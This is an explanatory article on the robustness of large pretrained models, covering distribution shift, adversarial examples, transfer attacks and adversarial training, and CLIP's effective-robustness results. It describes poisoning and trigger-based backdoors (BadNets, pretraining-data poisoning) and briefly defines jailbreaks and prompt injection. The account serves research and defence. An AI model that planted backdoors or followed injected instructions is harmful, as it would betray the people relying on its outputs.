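# The robustness of large pretrained models and of the models built on them

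## What did robustness mean when each model had one task?

Robustness, in machine learning, is the ability of a trained model to keep giving correct answers when conditions differ from those its builders prepared for. The difference may be accidental, such as a change of camera, or deliberate. Until about 2020, most robustness research concerned models with a single task, such as recognising handwritten digits or sorting photographs into a thousand categories. Many systems now start from a foundation model, also called a large pretrained model, which a developer trains on large amounts of broad data and others adapt to many tasks. Most of the robustness concepts that researchers apply to these models come from the older work.

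### The standard setting

In the older setting, an engineer began with a collection of examples, each an input paired with its correct answer, or label. Many of the early papers use MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, which has ten labels, one for each digit. The engineer set aside part of the data as a test set, trained a network on the rest, and reported the share of test examples that the network classified correctly.

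Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) stated this in general form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Pairs (x, y) come from a distribution D, where x is an input and y is one of k labels. A loss function L(θ, x, y) is large when a model with parameters θ answers badly. The goal of training is to find the θ that makes the average loss over D small. Since the training and test examples both come from D, accuracy on the test set is a fair guide to accuracy on further examples from D, but not on inputs from another source or inputs that someone has tampered with.

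### Shifted data, altered inputs, tampered training

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, with no attacker involved. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten datasets in which such differences arise naturally. One contains 455,954 small images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to tell whether the centre of each image contains tumour. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports that a standard network trained on images from three of these hospitals correctly classified 96.6% of held-out images from the same three, but only 78.7% and 67.3% of images from the other two.

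A shift can also occur among groups that the training data did include, when their proportions change or when users care about the worst-served group. Koh and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies land use from satellite images with 55.3% accuracy for the Americas and 32.8% for Africa. They left out datasets in which shift hardly changed accuracy, so their collection shows how large the drop can be, but not how often one occurs. They also warn that robustness to one shift may not carry over to another, so a model that handles corrupted images may still fail on photographs from a new source. Models with higher ordinary accuracy tend to do better on shifted data as well, so researchers separately measure effective robustness, the accuracy on shifted data beyond what ordinary test accuracy would predict.

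An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet, an image classifier of the time, recognised correctly, and used an optimisation procedure to find very small changes that would produce a label of their choice. The altered photographs printed in the paper look the same as the originals, but AlexNet classified every one as an ostrich. Random noise has a much weaker effect. On MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet about half still got the right label. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

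Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker adds or changes training data to change how the trained model behaves. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) used poisoning to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, the trigger. The trigger was a small sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note, on a traffic sign. The backdoored classifier labelled a stop sign with the sticker as a speed limit, but its accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1%, so a customer who tested it on clean images would have accepted it. Gu and colleagues contrast this with an earlier attack that poisoned a tenth of the data and made a model misclassify one class 99% of the time. That attack needed less control over training, but an ordinary test set would have exposed it.

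### How small changes add up

The formal definition of an adversarial example is short. Let f be a classifier and x an image, written as a list of n numbers between 0 and 1. Then x' = x + d is an adversarial example with budget ε (epsilon) if

|dᵢ| ≤ ε for every i, and f(x') ≠ f(x).

In words, the model's answer changes even though no pixel value moves by more than ε. Researchers normally start from an image the model classifies correctly, so the new answer is an error. A common choice is ε = 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. The bound is a convenient substitute for "looks the same to a person", and Mądry and colleagues leave fuller notions of visual similarity to future work.

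Why should such small changes matter? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, answered with the simplest possible model, a linear one. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

To raise the score, an attacker adds ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every input with a negative weight. Each change raises the score by ε|wᵢ|, so the total increase is ε × m × n, where m is the average absolute weight and n is the number of inputs.

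An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 inputs. With ε = 8/255 and an average absolute weight of 0.001, an attacker can move the score by 8/255 × 0.001 × 150,528, or about 4.7, without visibly changing any pixel. If the model converts its score into a probability with the usual logistic function, a rise of 4.7 in the score raises a probability of 10% to about 93%. If the attacker instead tossed a coin for each input to decide whether to add or subtract ε, the contributions would mostly cancel, and with weights of equal size the score would typically move by only about 0.012. The size of the possible movement also depends on the number of inputs. For an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels, the same ε and average weight allow a movement of only about 0.025.

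A neural network has no single list of weights from pixels to score. An attacker can, however, compute the gradient, which tells how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each input, and use its signs in place of the signs of the weights:

d = ε × sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)).

Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method. Their best-known demonstration, which the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reprints, is a photograph of a panda that a network classifies as a gibbon after the change. (*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still introduces the subject with a panda.)

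The method's success does not prove that linearity is what makes deep networks vulnerable. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption directly on networks that are linear within each of many small regions of the input space. The original image and its adversarial version lay in different regions, and the networks were less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The arithmetic above holds for linear models with many inputs and gives an effective way to attack deep networks, but whether it explains their vulnerability remains in dispute.

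### Attackers and defences

A threat model specifies what an attacker knows, can do and wants. With full access, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients on it. With query access, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the answers. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) assumes that the attacker sees only the labels a model returns for chosen inputs, yet 84.24% of its adversarial examples fooled a network hosted by the company MetaMind. With no access, the attacker cannot send trial queries and must prepare the attack on another model. The threat model must also specify which changes are allowed (ε, in the definition above) and whether the attacker wants any wrong answer or a particular one. An attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack has its intended effect, means little without these details and an account of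 how attempts were counted.

Attackers without full access usually rely on a transfer attack, in which they compute an adversarial example on one model, the surrogate, and use it against another, the target. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, observed that this often works even when the two models differ in design and training data, provided that both perform the same task. An attacker can build the surrogate by sending inputs to the target and training on the labels it returns. With 800 queries and a simple logistic regression surrogate, they made a classifier hosted by Amazon misclassify 96.19% of the adversarial inputs and one hosted by Google 88.94%. In their tests on MNIST, adversarial examples transferred between logistic regression models more than 94% of the time and between neural networks at least 49% of the time. The rates varied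 widely between different kinds of model. A support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the examples computed on a logistic regression model, whereas a neural network, the most resistant target, misclassified only 0.82% of those from the least effective surrogate. The gradient-sign attacks in these experiments could also change a pixel by a quarter or more of the range from black to white, which is clearly visible.

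The main defence is adversarial training, in which the model trains on adversarial examples so that it learns to resist them. Goodfellow and colleagues generated fresh ones throughout training and mixed them with clean images; on MNIST, the error rate under the fast gradient sign method fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues recast the idea as a problem with two nested parts:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) from D of [ max over allowed d of L(θ, x + d, y) ].

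The inner part looks for the most damaging allowed change to each example, and the outer part looks for parameters that keep the loss low despite that change. The inner search took many small gradient steps, bringing the image back within the budget after each one. Using many steps mattered because, at large ε, a network trained only against the one-step method showed no resistance to the many-step attack.

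On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, their network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. When attacks could change each pixel by up to eight brightness steps, it classified 45.8% correctly under the strongest attack with full access to the network, and 64.2% under the corresponding transfer attack from an independently trained copy. Ordinary training of such a network could reach 95.2% on unaltered images, so the defence lowered accuracy when there was no attack. The 45.8% is an upper estimate, since a better attack could only lower it. The training objective also covers only the changes that the threat model allows.

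### Building one model from another

Few engineers train a large network from scratch if they can avoid it. They usually adapt one that someone else has already put through pretraining, a long first phase of training on broad data. The result is called a downstream model. CLIP and GPT-3, both from OpenAI, illustrate the different kinds of adaptation. CLIP is an image model, and GPT-3 is a language model that learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next.

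In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, each with the text that accompanied it, without a fixed list of categories. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. An encoder is a network that turns an input into a list of numbers, called features, that other models can use. In each training step, the encoders process 32,768 images and their texts. Training adjusts the encoders so that each image's features move closer to those of its own text and further from those of the other texts in that step.

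Zero-shot use means using a pretrained model on a task without training it on examples of that task. To sort pictures of pets by breed with CLIP, a user writes a phrase such as "a photo of a boxer, a type of pet" for every breed, computes the features of each phrase, and picks the phrase whose features are closest to the picture's. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, this method was 76.2% accurate, matching the original ResNet-50, which was trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled examples. It did poorly on some specialised tasks, including detecting tumours in lymph nodes and recognising German traffic signs. With a language model, a user can paste in a film review and ask whether it is favourable.

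A user with some labelled examples can also freeze the encoder, leaving its parameters unchanged, and train a small classifier on its features. With a linear classifier, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet rose to 85.4%. The user can likewise train a small classifier of reviews on a language model's internal features. Alternatively, the user can fine-tune the pretrained model, which means continuing its training on a smaller dataset for a particular use, such as a company's past exchanges with its customers. Radford and colleagues cite earlier evidence that fine-tuning the whole network beats a linear classifier on most image tasks, and they point out that fine-tuning alters the features.

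In distillation, a smaller model (the student) learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one (the teacher) without taking over its parameters. An engineer might train a compact image classifier to reproduce CLIP's scores, or a small language model to reproduce a large one's answers. An attacker who trains a surrogate on the labels returned by a target model is using a crude form of distillation.

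Language models that follow instructions have also led to new names for attacks. A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model do something its safety training taught it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone places text in material a language model reads, such as a web page, and the model follows that text as an instruction.

General-purpose models like these lack several features of the older setting. A digit classifier has one task, whereas users choose the tasks of CLIP or GPT-3 after pretraining. The classifier also has a known test distribution, but nobody can specify in advance the distribution of everything people will type into a language model. Each digit has one right answer from a fixed set of ten, while a request for a summary has many acceptable replies, and researchers disagree about what counts as an error in such cases. Finally, in the older setting, one owner normally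 controlled the whole training process, from data collection to the final test. With a downstream model, one organisation does the pretraining and another does the adaptation, often without seeing the pretraining data.

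## Why did researchers call for separate work on pretrained models?

The call for separate research began because, by 2021, many applications depended on very few models. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a long report by more than a hundred researchers, most of them at Stanford University. They observed that almost all of the best language-processing systems were adapted from a handful of models. One of these was BERT, a Google language model that learned by guessing missing words. Google's search engine, which had four billion users, already used BERT as one of its signals. An improvement to such a model could benefit every system built on it, but a flaw could also spread to all of them.

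The researchers chose the word "foundation" partly because these models are unfinished until someone adapts them, and partly because a building is only as safe as its foundation. They added that nobody yet knew enough to say whether the existing models were trustworthy foundations.

### One model under many applications

In the report's chapter on security, Bommasani and colleagues compare the foundation model to an operating system, the software (such as Windows) that a computer's other programs run on. Because so much depends on a foundation model, it may become a single point of failure, and attackers have good reason to target it.

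Bommasani and colleagues describe how an attacker could poison the pretraining data, and the damage might then reach every application built on the model. Developers collect much of that data from the web with little checking, so anyone who can publish a page has some chance of contributing to it. They cite an experiment on models like CLIP in which a targeted attack needed changes to only two of the three million training examples.

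An attacker could instead leave the training alone and alter an input so that the foundation model computes very different features for it. A downstream classifier that uses those features would then receive corrupted input, even if the attacker had never seen the classifier. In older transfer attacks, the surrogate and the target performed the same task. Here, shared features might allow the attack to transfer even when the tasks differ.

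The report's chapter on AI safety adds a concern about failures that occur together. Suppose one model looks for tumours in medical scans, a second model checks its work, and each misses 1% of tumours. If the misses are independent, both models miss 1 tumour in 10,000. If both models inherit all their misses from the same foundation model, they both miss 1 in 100. The second model then adds no protection, although each model's accuracy is unchanged. Measurements are needed to determine how often real systems fail together.

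A foundation model could also help defenders. Bommasani and colleagues call it a possible "choke point", where one defence protects everything downstream. They cite evidence that a model trained to resist adversarial examples can stay resistant after a developer adapts it to another task. A large provider can also spend far more on security than the developer of any single application, as providers of operating systems, databases and web browsers already do.

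If twenty applications share a pretrained model, one attack may work against all of them, and one defence may protect them all. If they used twenty unrelated models, an attacker would need twenty attacks and the developers would need twenty defences. Sharing a model could therefore help either attackers or defenders, depending on whether anyone knows how to build a good defence and whether the provider pays for it.

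The comparison with an operating system is also weaker for repairs than for attacks. When the maker of an operating system fixes a fault, it can send the fix to every computer. A company that has fine-tuned a foundation model has its own altered copy of the parameters, which a repair to the original doesn't change. Even if the company kept the encoder frozen, a repaired encoder might produce different features, and if it did, the company would have to retrain the classifier that uses them. A defence at the choke point is therefore most useful when it is in place before anyone adapts the model, or when the provider runs the model itself.

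### The caveat about scale

Bommasani and colleagues reported that foundation models had seen "little gains in robustness to worst-case adversarial perturbations", though they had some reason to expect more. Earlier studies suggested that learning to resist adversarial examples takes far more data than ordinary training, but that unlabelled data can supply much of what is missing. In some settings, a robust model also has to be larger. Foundation models are trained on plenty of data and have many parameters.

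The results on distribution shift were more encouraging. CLIP only matched ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but it scored 6 percentage points higher on a newly collected version of the test set and 35 points higher on sketches of the same kinds of object. The researchers expected other shifts to remain difficult, including changes in facts about the world after training. They also left open whether resistance to accidental change would help against attackers with limited queries or computing power.

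Five years later, the caveat about worst-case attacks still applies to image models. According to *DarkLLM* (2026), large vision models remain highly susceptible to adversarial changes despite their ability to generalise. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) compared two open models that answer questions about pictures, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision. The attack used the many-step method of Mądry and colleagues and aimed to produce any wrong answer. Llama 3.2 Vision was less accurate before the attack but lost less accuracy under it, particularly when the attack could make larger changes.

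### Ten problems and a theory of inheritance

Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *10 Security and Privacy Problems in Large Foundation Models*, made the same comparison with an operating system and turned the worry into a list of research problems. They complained that researchers had concentrated on making pretrained encoders more accurate and had largely ignored attackers. They sorted the problems by the usual aims of computer security: confidentiality (keeping information from people who should not have it), integrity (preventing unauthorised changes) and availability (keeping a system usable).

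Six of the ten problems concern confidentiality. They include finding out whether someone's photographs were in the training data, reconstructing training examples, and stealing an encoder's parameters. The availability problem is that an attacker might slow a model down by poisoning its training data or by giving it inputs that take unusually long to process.

The integrity problems are the ones closest to robustness:

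- Poisoning attacks interfere with training. When Jia and colleagues wrote, it was an open question how to poison pretraining data so that the classifiers built on the encoder would be inaccurate in general.
- Evasion attacks alter the input when the model is in use. Adversarial examples belong here.
- Backdoor attacks do both. Jia and colleagues reported that existing defences for classifiers did not adequately protect encoders.

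Jia and colleagues discuss how adversarial training, a known defence against evasion, has to change for encoders. Adversarial training for a classifier relies on each image's correct label, but an encoder often learns from images without labels. One common method makes two altered versions of a picture, for example by cropping it and shifting its colours, and trains the encoder to give both versions similar features. The adversarial version looks for small changes to the picture that raise the pretraining loss, for instance by pushing those features apart, and trains the encoder to resist them. Jia and colleagues cite studies in which classifiers built on encoders trained this way were much more robust than those built on ordinary encoders.

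Most entries on the list concern whether an attack that researchers had already demonstrated on classifiers also works on pretrained models. The chapter is therefore better evidence of neglected work than of new kinds of threat. But with pretrained models, the attacker and the defender may both have to act without labels and without knowing the eventual task.

Chen, Raj and colleagues (2024), in *On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models*, moved the emphasis from attackers to the pretraining data. "Catastrophic inheritance" is their name for harm to downstream tasks that originates in flawed pretraining data. The flaws include duplicated or mislabelled examples, rare subjects with too few examples, test questions that have leaked into the training data, and abusive material. Their definition is

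CI = g(D_down, f(D_up, M, A_up), A_down).

The function f describes the pretraining, which starts from the data D_up, the model M and the training method A_up. The function g describes the harm that results when a developer adapts the pretrained model with the data D_down and the method A_down. The formula makes the harm depend on the adaptation as well as on the pretraining, which is a weaker and more plausible position than Bommasani and colleagues' statement that flaws are "blindly inherited by all adapted models". Chen and colleagues do not specify f or g, so the formula cannot yet predict whether a particular flaw will survive adaptation. The purpose of the research they propose is to find these functions.

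The researchers gave the example of wrong labels in pretraining data. In earlier experiments by Chen and others, a small amount of wrong labels could improve accuracy on ordinary test data, but any amount reduced accuracy on shifted data. A developer who compared two pretrained models on an ordinary test set might therefore choose the one that would do worse on shifted data.

Some of Chen and colleagues' other examples are weaker. They cite earlier work for the claim that fine-tuned models inherit about half of the adversarial and backdoor vulnerabilities of their pretrained originals, but they give the figure as "at least 50%" in one place and "approximately 50%" in another. They also cite a finding that fine-tuning a language model on as few as ten examples can damage its safety training. In that case, fine-tuning damages a strength of the original model rather than passing on a flaw in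 its pretraining data. They acknowledge that most of their cases come from small, well-structured datasets, which may not represent the data that large models process in use.

The researchers propose three kinds of work. The first is to add known flaws to clean pretraining data in controlled amounts and measure the effects downstream. The second is to try to explain those effects, for example by examining the model's features. The third is to look for repairs that do not require pretraining the model again, such as a small added layer that transforms its features, or "unlearning", which tries to remove the influence of particular data. The controlled experiments matter most for the argument, because a flaw shared by two models does not by itself show that one passed it to the other.

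### Tutorials, workshops and surveys

At NeurIPS, a large annual machine learning conference, Chen, Liu and Paul (2022) taught a tutorial called *Foundational Robustness of Foundation Models*, with sessions on models for images and for computer code. The abstract (NeurIPS, 2022) attributed "unprecedented challenges" to the volume of data and the complexity of the networks. Both had been growing for years, so the claimed difference from earlier models was one of degree.

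Two workshops on 15 December 2023 pointed to more specific changes. NeurIPS's *Workshop on robustness of zero/few-shot learning in foundation models (R0-FoMo)* (2023) focused on users who adapt a model with a handful of examples, or only with a description of the task. Its organisers wanted researchers to revisit earlier lessons, including those of adversarial training, for these users. Ordinary adversarial training needs labelled examples for the task and a training phase, and a zero-shot user has neither.

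The other workshop, NeurIPS's *Workshop on Distribution Shifts* (2023), dealt with changes in data. Its organisers noted that fine-tuned foundation models had the best results on several of the WILDS datasets but were still considerably less accurate on shifted data than on ordinary data. Fine-tuning could also remove some of the robustness gained in pretraining. The organisers argued that pretraining itself introduces a shift, since the pretraining data rarely resemble the data of the eventual task. They also asked what distribution shift means for a model that generates text or images, when a user makes a kind of request that was rare in the training data.

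Surveys have traced the new problems with pretrained models to different parts of the process. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *New Emerged Security and Privacy of Pre-trained Model*, attributed them to the training strategy and the size of the datasets. Fine-tuning adds a stage between the first training and use, which gives attackers another opportunity. They can target, for example, the stage in which developers train a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Yang and colleagues also asked which problems appear only as models grow, and described answering that question as a long-term endeavour.

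Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, emphasised how attacks affect one another. For example, poisoning a model's training data can make it easier to find out whose data the training set contains, while a backdoor can make the model harder to copy. They classified each attack by whether it starts from data or from a model, and by which of the two it compromises. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) is similarly broad, covering security together with bias, privacy, uncertainty and the difficulty of explaining a model's outputs.

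Wang and Luan give little space to classical adversarial attacks, the central problem of older robustness research, because they say other surveys cover them well. Some of the interactions they do describe predate foundation models. For example, an attacker who copies a model can use the copy to create adversarial examples, as happened in the attack on MetaMind's hosted classifier.

### A new label for old problems?

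Some of the field's own texts give a sceptic reason to doubt that pretrained models need separate work. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that the technology behind foundation models is not new, and that image researchers had been pretraining models on ImageNet and adapting them for at least a decade. In 2018, three years before the term "foundation model" appeared, researchers demonstrated attacks through transfer learning, in which the attacker exploits the public model from which a private one was made. Chen, Raj and colleagues cite that work as evidence for their own thesis. Schneider (2022), in *Foundation models in brief*, wrote that these models differ from earlier ones less in technical innovation than in the size of the models and their data. Yang and colleagues argue that pretrained models face new threats, but they allow that many attacks follow traditional methods and that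 the boundary between pretrained and traditional models is often blurred.

Some of the institutional growth is a change of theme within an existing field. A workshop series on adversarial machine learning at CVPR, a major computer vision conference, was subtitled "Robustness of Foundation Models" in its fourth edition (2024) and "Foundation Models + X" in its fifth (2025). The calls for papers from CVPR (2024) and CVPR (2025) list almost the same topics, including adversarial attacks on computer vision tasks and the robustness of deep learning systems, both of which would have suited a workshop before 2020. Meetings and surveys are evidence that researchers found the label useful, but not that the problems behind it are distinct.

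The sceptical argument is limited because most of those who called for separate work did not need to claim that anyone had invented a new attack. A weakness that mattered little in one classifier may matter a great deal in thousands of applications, and a different organisation may then be best placed to defend against it. The case for studying pretrained models separately depends on what happens when people build on them, and it rests on four claims that experiments can test.

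### Four claims to test

Downstream models inherit weaknesses from the foundation model. To test this, researchers need a comparison group, because adversarial examples also transfer between models with no common origin, as Papernot and colleagues found. If an attack computed on a public encoder fools 70% of the classifiers built on it and 50% of equally accurate classifiers built on something else, only the difference of 20 percentage points is evidence of inheritance. For a backdoor, the right comparison is a model adapted in the same way from a clean copy of the foundation model.

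Downstream models can also inherit strengths. If the choke-point argument is right, a model adapted from a robust encoder should resist attacks better than one adapted from an ordinary encoder of similar accuracy, and it should still do so after the kinds of fine-tuning that developers use in practice. If every developer has to repeat the adversarial training to keep this benefit, the provider's defence has saved them little work.

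Scale changes the balance between attack and defence, but it could favour either side. Larger models and datasets may make robust training possible, but no one can check every page in a dataset taken from the web. A fair test would vary model size while keeping the design, training and attacker's resources as constant as possible. The comparison of LLaVA with Llama 3.2 Vision cannot isolate the effect of scale because the models also differ in design and training.

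Older definitions of an adversarial example do not fit encoders. The condition f(x') ≠ f(x) suits a classifier, which returns a single label. But almost any change to an image slightly alters at least one of an encoder's features, so nearly every altered image would count as adversarial. Bommasani and colleagues instead refer to small changes that produce "very different features", which requires a measure of difference and a threshold. No threshold will suit every use, because the same shift in features may change one downstream classifier's label and leave another's unchanged.

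Limiting the size of the change also causes problems. Bommasani and colleagues describe a well-known demonstration in which CLIP classified an apple as an iPod because someone had stuck a label with the word "iPod" on it. The label is plainly visible and changes many pixels by far more than eight brightness steps. A test that allows only imperceptible changes would miss this failure, which anyone could cause with a pen and paper.

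## Does broad pretraining help when the data change?

Broad pretraining produced the first large and consistent gains on several kinds of shifted images where earlier methods had failed. Researchers have since debated whether the models can handle unfamiliar images or had just seen similar ones in training. They have also found that fine-tuning can undo much of the gain. Most of the evidence consists of effective robustness scores, so knowing exactly how these are defined makes the debate easier to follow.

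### Separating robustness from accuracy

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) proposed the measure in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* to clear up a confusion in earlier work. Suppose one model scores 80% on an ordinary test set and 75% on a shifted one, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second model loses 14 points and the first loses only 5, but a ranking by shifted accuracy alone would put the second ahead merely because it is a better classifier in general.

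To separate the two, Taori and colleagues tested 78 existing models, all trained on ImageNet in the standard way, on both ImageNet's own test set and a shifted set with compatible categories. They plotted each model's shifted accuracy against its ordinary accuracy, and the points lay close to a line. They fitted this line after converting each accuracy p to log(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each extra percentage point is harder to gain. The fit was almost perfect for ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, and nearly as good for ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects from odd angles and against unusual backgrounds.

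The fitted line gives a function β. For any ordinary accuracy, β is the shifted accuracy to expect from a standard model. The effective robustness of a model f is the amount by which it beats that expectation:

ρ(f) = acc_shift(f) − β(acc_standard(f)).

In an invented example, a model scores 75% on the ordinary test set and 62% on the shifted set. Standard models that score 75% on the ordinary set usually score 50% on the shifted set, so this model's ρ is 12 points. It still loses 13 points when the data change. A model that lost nothing would score 75% on both sets and have a ρ of 25 points.

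A technique can raise ρ while making a model worse, if ordinary accuracy falls further than the line would suggest. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy compared with the same model without the technique. Adversarial training shows why both measures are needed. On a test that required classifying the hardest of several nearly identical video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but for models of the ResNet-50 design the average relative robustness was −8.5 points. Their accuracy fell less between the two tests because it was lower to begin with.

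The full study covered 204 models, many of which used techniques meant to improve robustness. Most of these techniques gave no effective robustness on natural shifts, in which the images are unaltered and only their source or content changes. Robustness to artificial noise and blur was at best a weak guide to robustness on natural shifts. Extra training data was the main exception, but the gains were small. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories instead of the usual thousand gained 2.1 points, and networks trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5 points. One network trained on 300 million images from Google did slightly worse than the line predicted.

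### The CLIP result of 2021

CLIP's developers applied the same measure to seven natural shifts. Besides ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, they used ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and other renditions), ImageNet Sketch, ImageNet-A (photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified) and two sets of video frames. Zero-shot CLIP closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted sets.

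Adapting CLIP to ImageNet with a linear classifier raised its accuracy there by 9.2 percentage points, which its developers equated with about three years of progress in the field, but average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, give the figures for five of the sets:

| Test set | Zero-shot (%) | With linear classifier (%) | Change (points) |
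|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 85.4 | +9.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.1 | 75.9 | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 88.9 | 84.2 | −4.7 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 60.2 | 57.4 | −2.8 |
| ObjectNet | 70.0 | 66.2 | −3.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.2 | 75.3 | −1.9 |
| Average of the five shifted sets | 73.3 | 71.8 | −1.5 |

Accuracy rose on only one shifted set, ImageNetV2, whose makers copied ImageNet's collection procedure more closely than the makers of the other sets did. The extra accuracy therefore seems to have been largely specific to ImageNet.

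Effective robustness fell much more than the average in the table, because the line predicts higher accuracy on the shifted data for a model that scores 85.4% on ImageNet than for one that scores 76.2%. Almost all of CLIP's advantage on this measure disappeared. A classifier trained on 16 labelled examples per category matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but was less robust, and the advantage shrank further with more examples.

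### What caused the gain?

CLIP differed from earlier image models in several ways. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training images, the distribution they came from, learning from text, written prompts at test time, and the training objective that matches images with texts.

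Earlier work had suggested that the number of images was an unlikely cause. Training models on a random fraction of a dataset lowered their accuracy but left them on the same line.

To isolate the effect of text, Fang and colleagues trained one model on images with captions, as CLIP was, and another on the same images with category labels. They got the captions by tracing 463,622 of ImageNet's training images back to the photo-sharing site Flickr and recovering the titles, descriptions and tags that users had written. On most of the shifts, both kinds of model followed the same line relating accuracy on ImageNet to accuracy on the shifted data, and neither came close to the effective robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting with OpenAI's text encoder raised accuracy but added no effective robustness.

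In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues used almost 15 million captioned Flickr photographs, a collection on which CLIP-style training does improve robustness. They took a model that had learned features from the pictures alone and fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 1.7 million pictures whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet category. This classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on the whole collection with its captions. The two models had similar effective robustness, although the classifier's training had used hardly any language.

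Prompts did not explain the gain either. Among more than a hundred variations, some appeared to raise effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy. Mixing a model's answers with random guesses has the same effect, because guesses are equally inaccurate on both test sets and so bring the two scores closer together. The training objective also gave little or no effective robustness when the training images came only from ImageNet.

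Fang and colleagues concluded that the training distribution accounts for nearly all of the gain. Text still helps indirectly, because developers who train on captions don't have to pay people to label a varied collection of images. The researchers could not repeat the experiment on OpenAI's private training data, and their own models were far less accurate than OpenAI's. They also reached their conclusion by ruling out other explanations, which leaves open the large question of which property of the images matters.

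Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, found that adding more sources of pretraining data does not by itself make a model more robust. They trained CLIP models on images and text from six sources, including Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit and the stock-photo company Shutterstock. No source was best on every test. Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, while Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. On ImageNetV2, models trained on any of the six sources followed the same line relating accuracy on that test to accuracy on ImageNet.

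Nguyen and colleagues then mixed Flickr images with images from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. A model trained on 7.5 million images from each source had effective robustness between those of models trained on 15 million images from Flickr or LAION alone. Using all 30 million images gave the same result, so having fewer images from each source did not explain it. As they varied the proportions, effective robustness changed smoothly from one single-source model's level to the other's. Averaging the outputs of two separately trained models also gave an intermediate result.

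A mixture can still be a sensible choice for a developer who doesn't know which shift to expect, because it is more robust than the worst source alone, though less robust than the best. But a developer who cares about one particular shift can add millions of images, improve ordinary accuracy, and still get less effective robustness than the best single source would have given. These experiments used far fewer images than OpenAI did and tested only ImageNet categories.

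### Had CLIP already seen the test?

The test sets are shifted relative to ImageNet's photographs. Sketches are unusual for a model trained only on ImageNet, but they are common on the web, where CLIP's training images came from. CLIP's success on the shifted sets may therefore owe more to training on similar images than to coping with change.

CLIP's developers searched their training data for copies of test images. Across 35 datasets the median overlap was 2.2%, and it rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. This rules out simple copying as the main explanation, but a model can also learn from images that merely resemble those in the test. The developers' results on MNIST gave some reason to suspect this. They found almost nothing like its handwritten digits in the training data, and zero-shot CLIP classified only 88% of them correctly, fewer than a simple linear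 method using the raw pixels. They wrote that CLIP does little to solve the underlying problem of generalizing to unfamiliar data, and that they had instead tried to avoid it by training on so much data that nothing would be unfamiliar.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested the objection by removing training images that closely resembled test images. They used the public LAION dataset and measured how similar two images were by comparing their features from a CLIP encoder. Similarity clearly mattered, since a CLIP model trained on LAION classified 35% of test sketches correctly when nothing in LAION closely resembled them, and up to 69% when LAION contained a duplicate.

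For each sketch in the test set, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, then removed every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that one. Afterwards, the LAION data were no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet was. They deleted 8.3 million of the roughly 201 million training images in total and trained a new CLIP model on the rest.

The model trained without the lookalikes scored 44.8% on sketches, compared with 50.2% for a model trained on the full set. A standard model with the same ImageNet accuracy, 68.3%, would be expected to score only about 14% on sketches. So lookalikes explained some of the accuracy, but the model still had an effective robustness of about 30 points without them.

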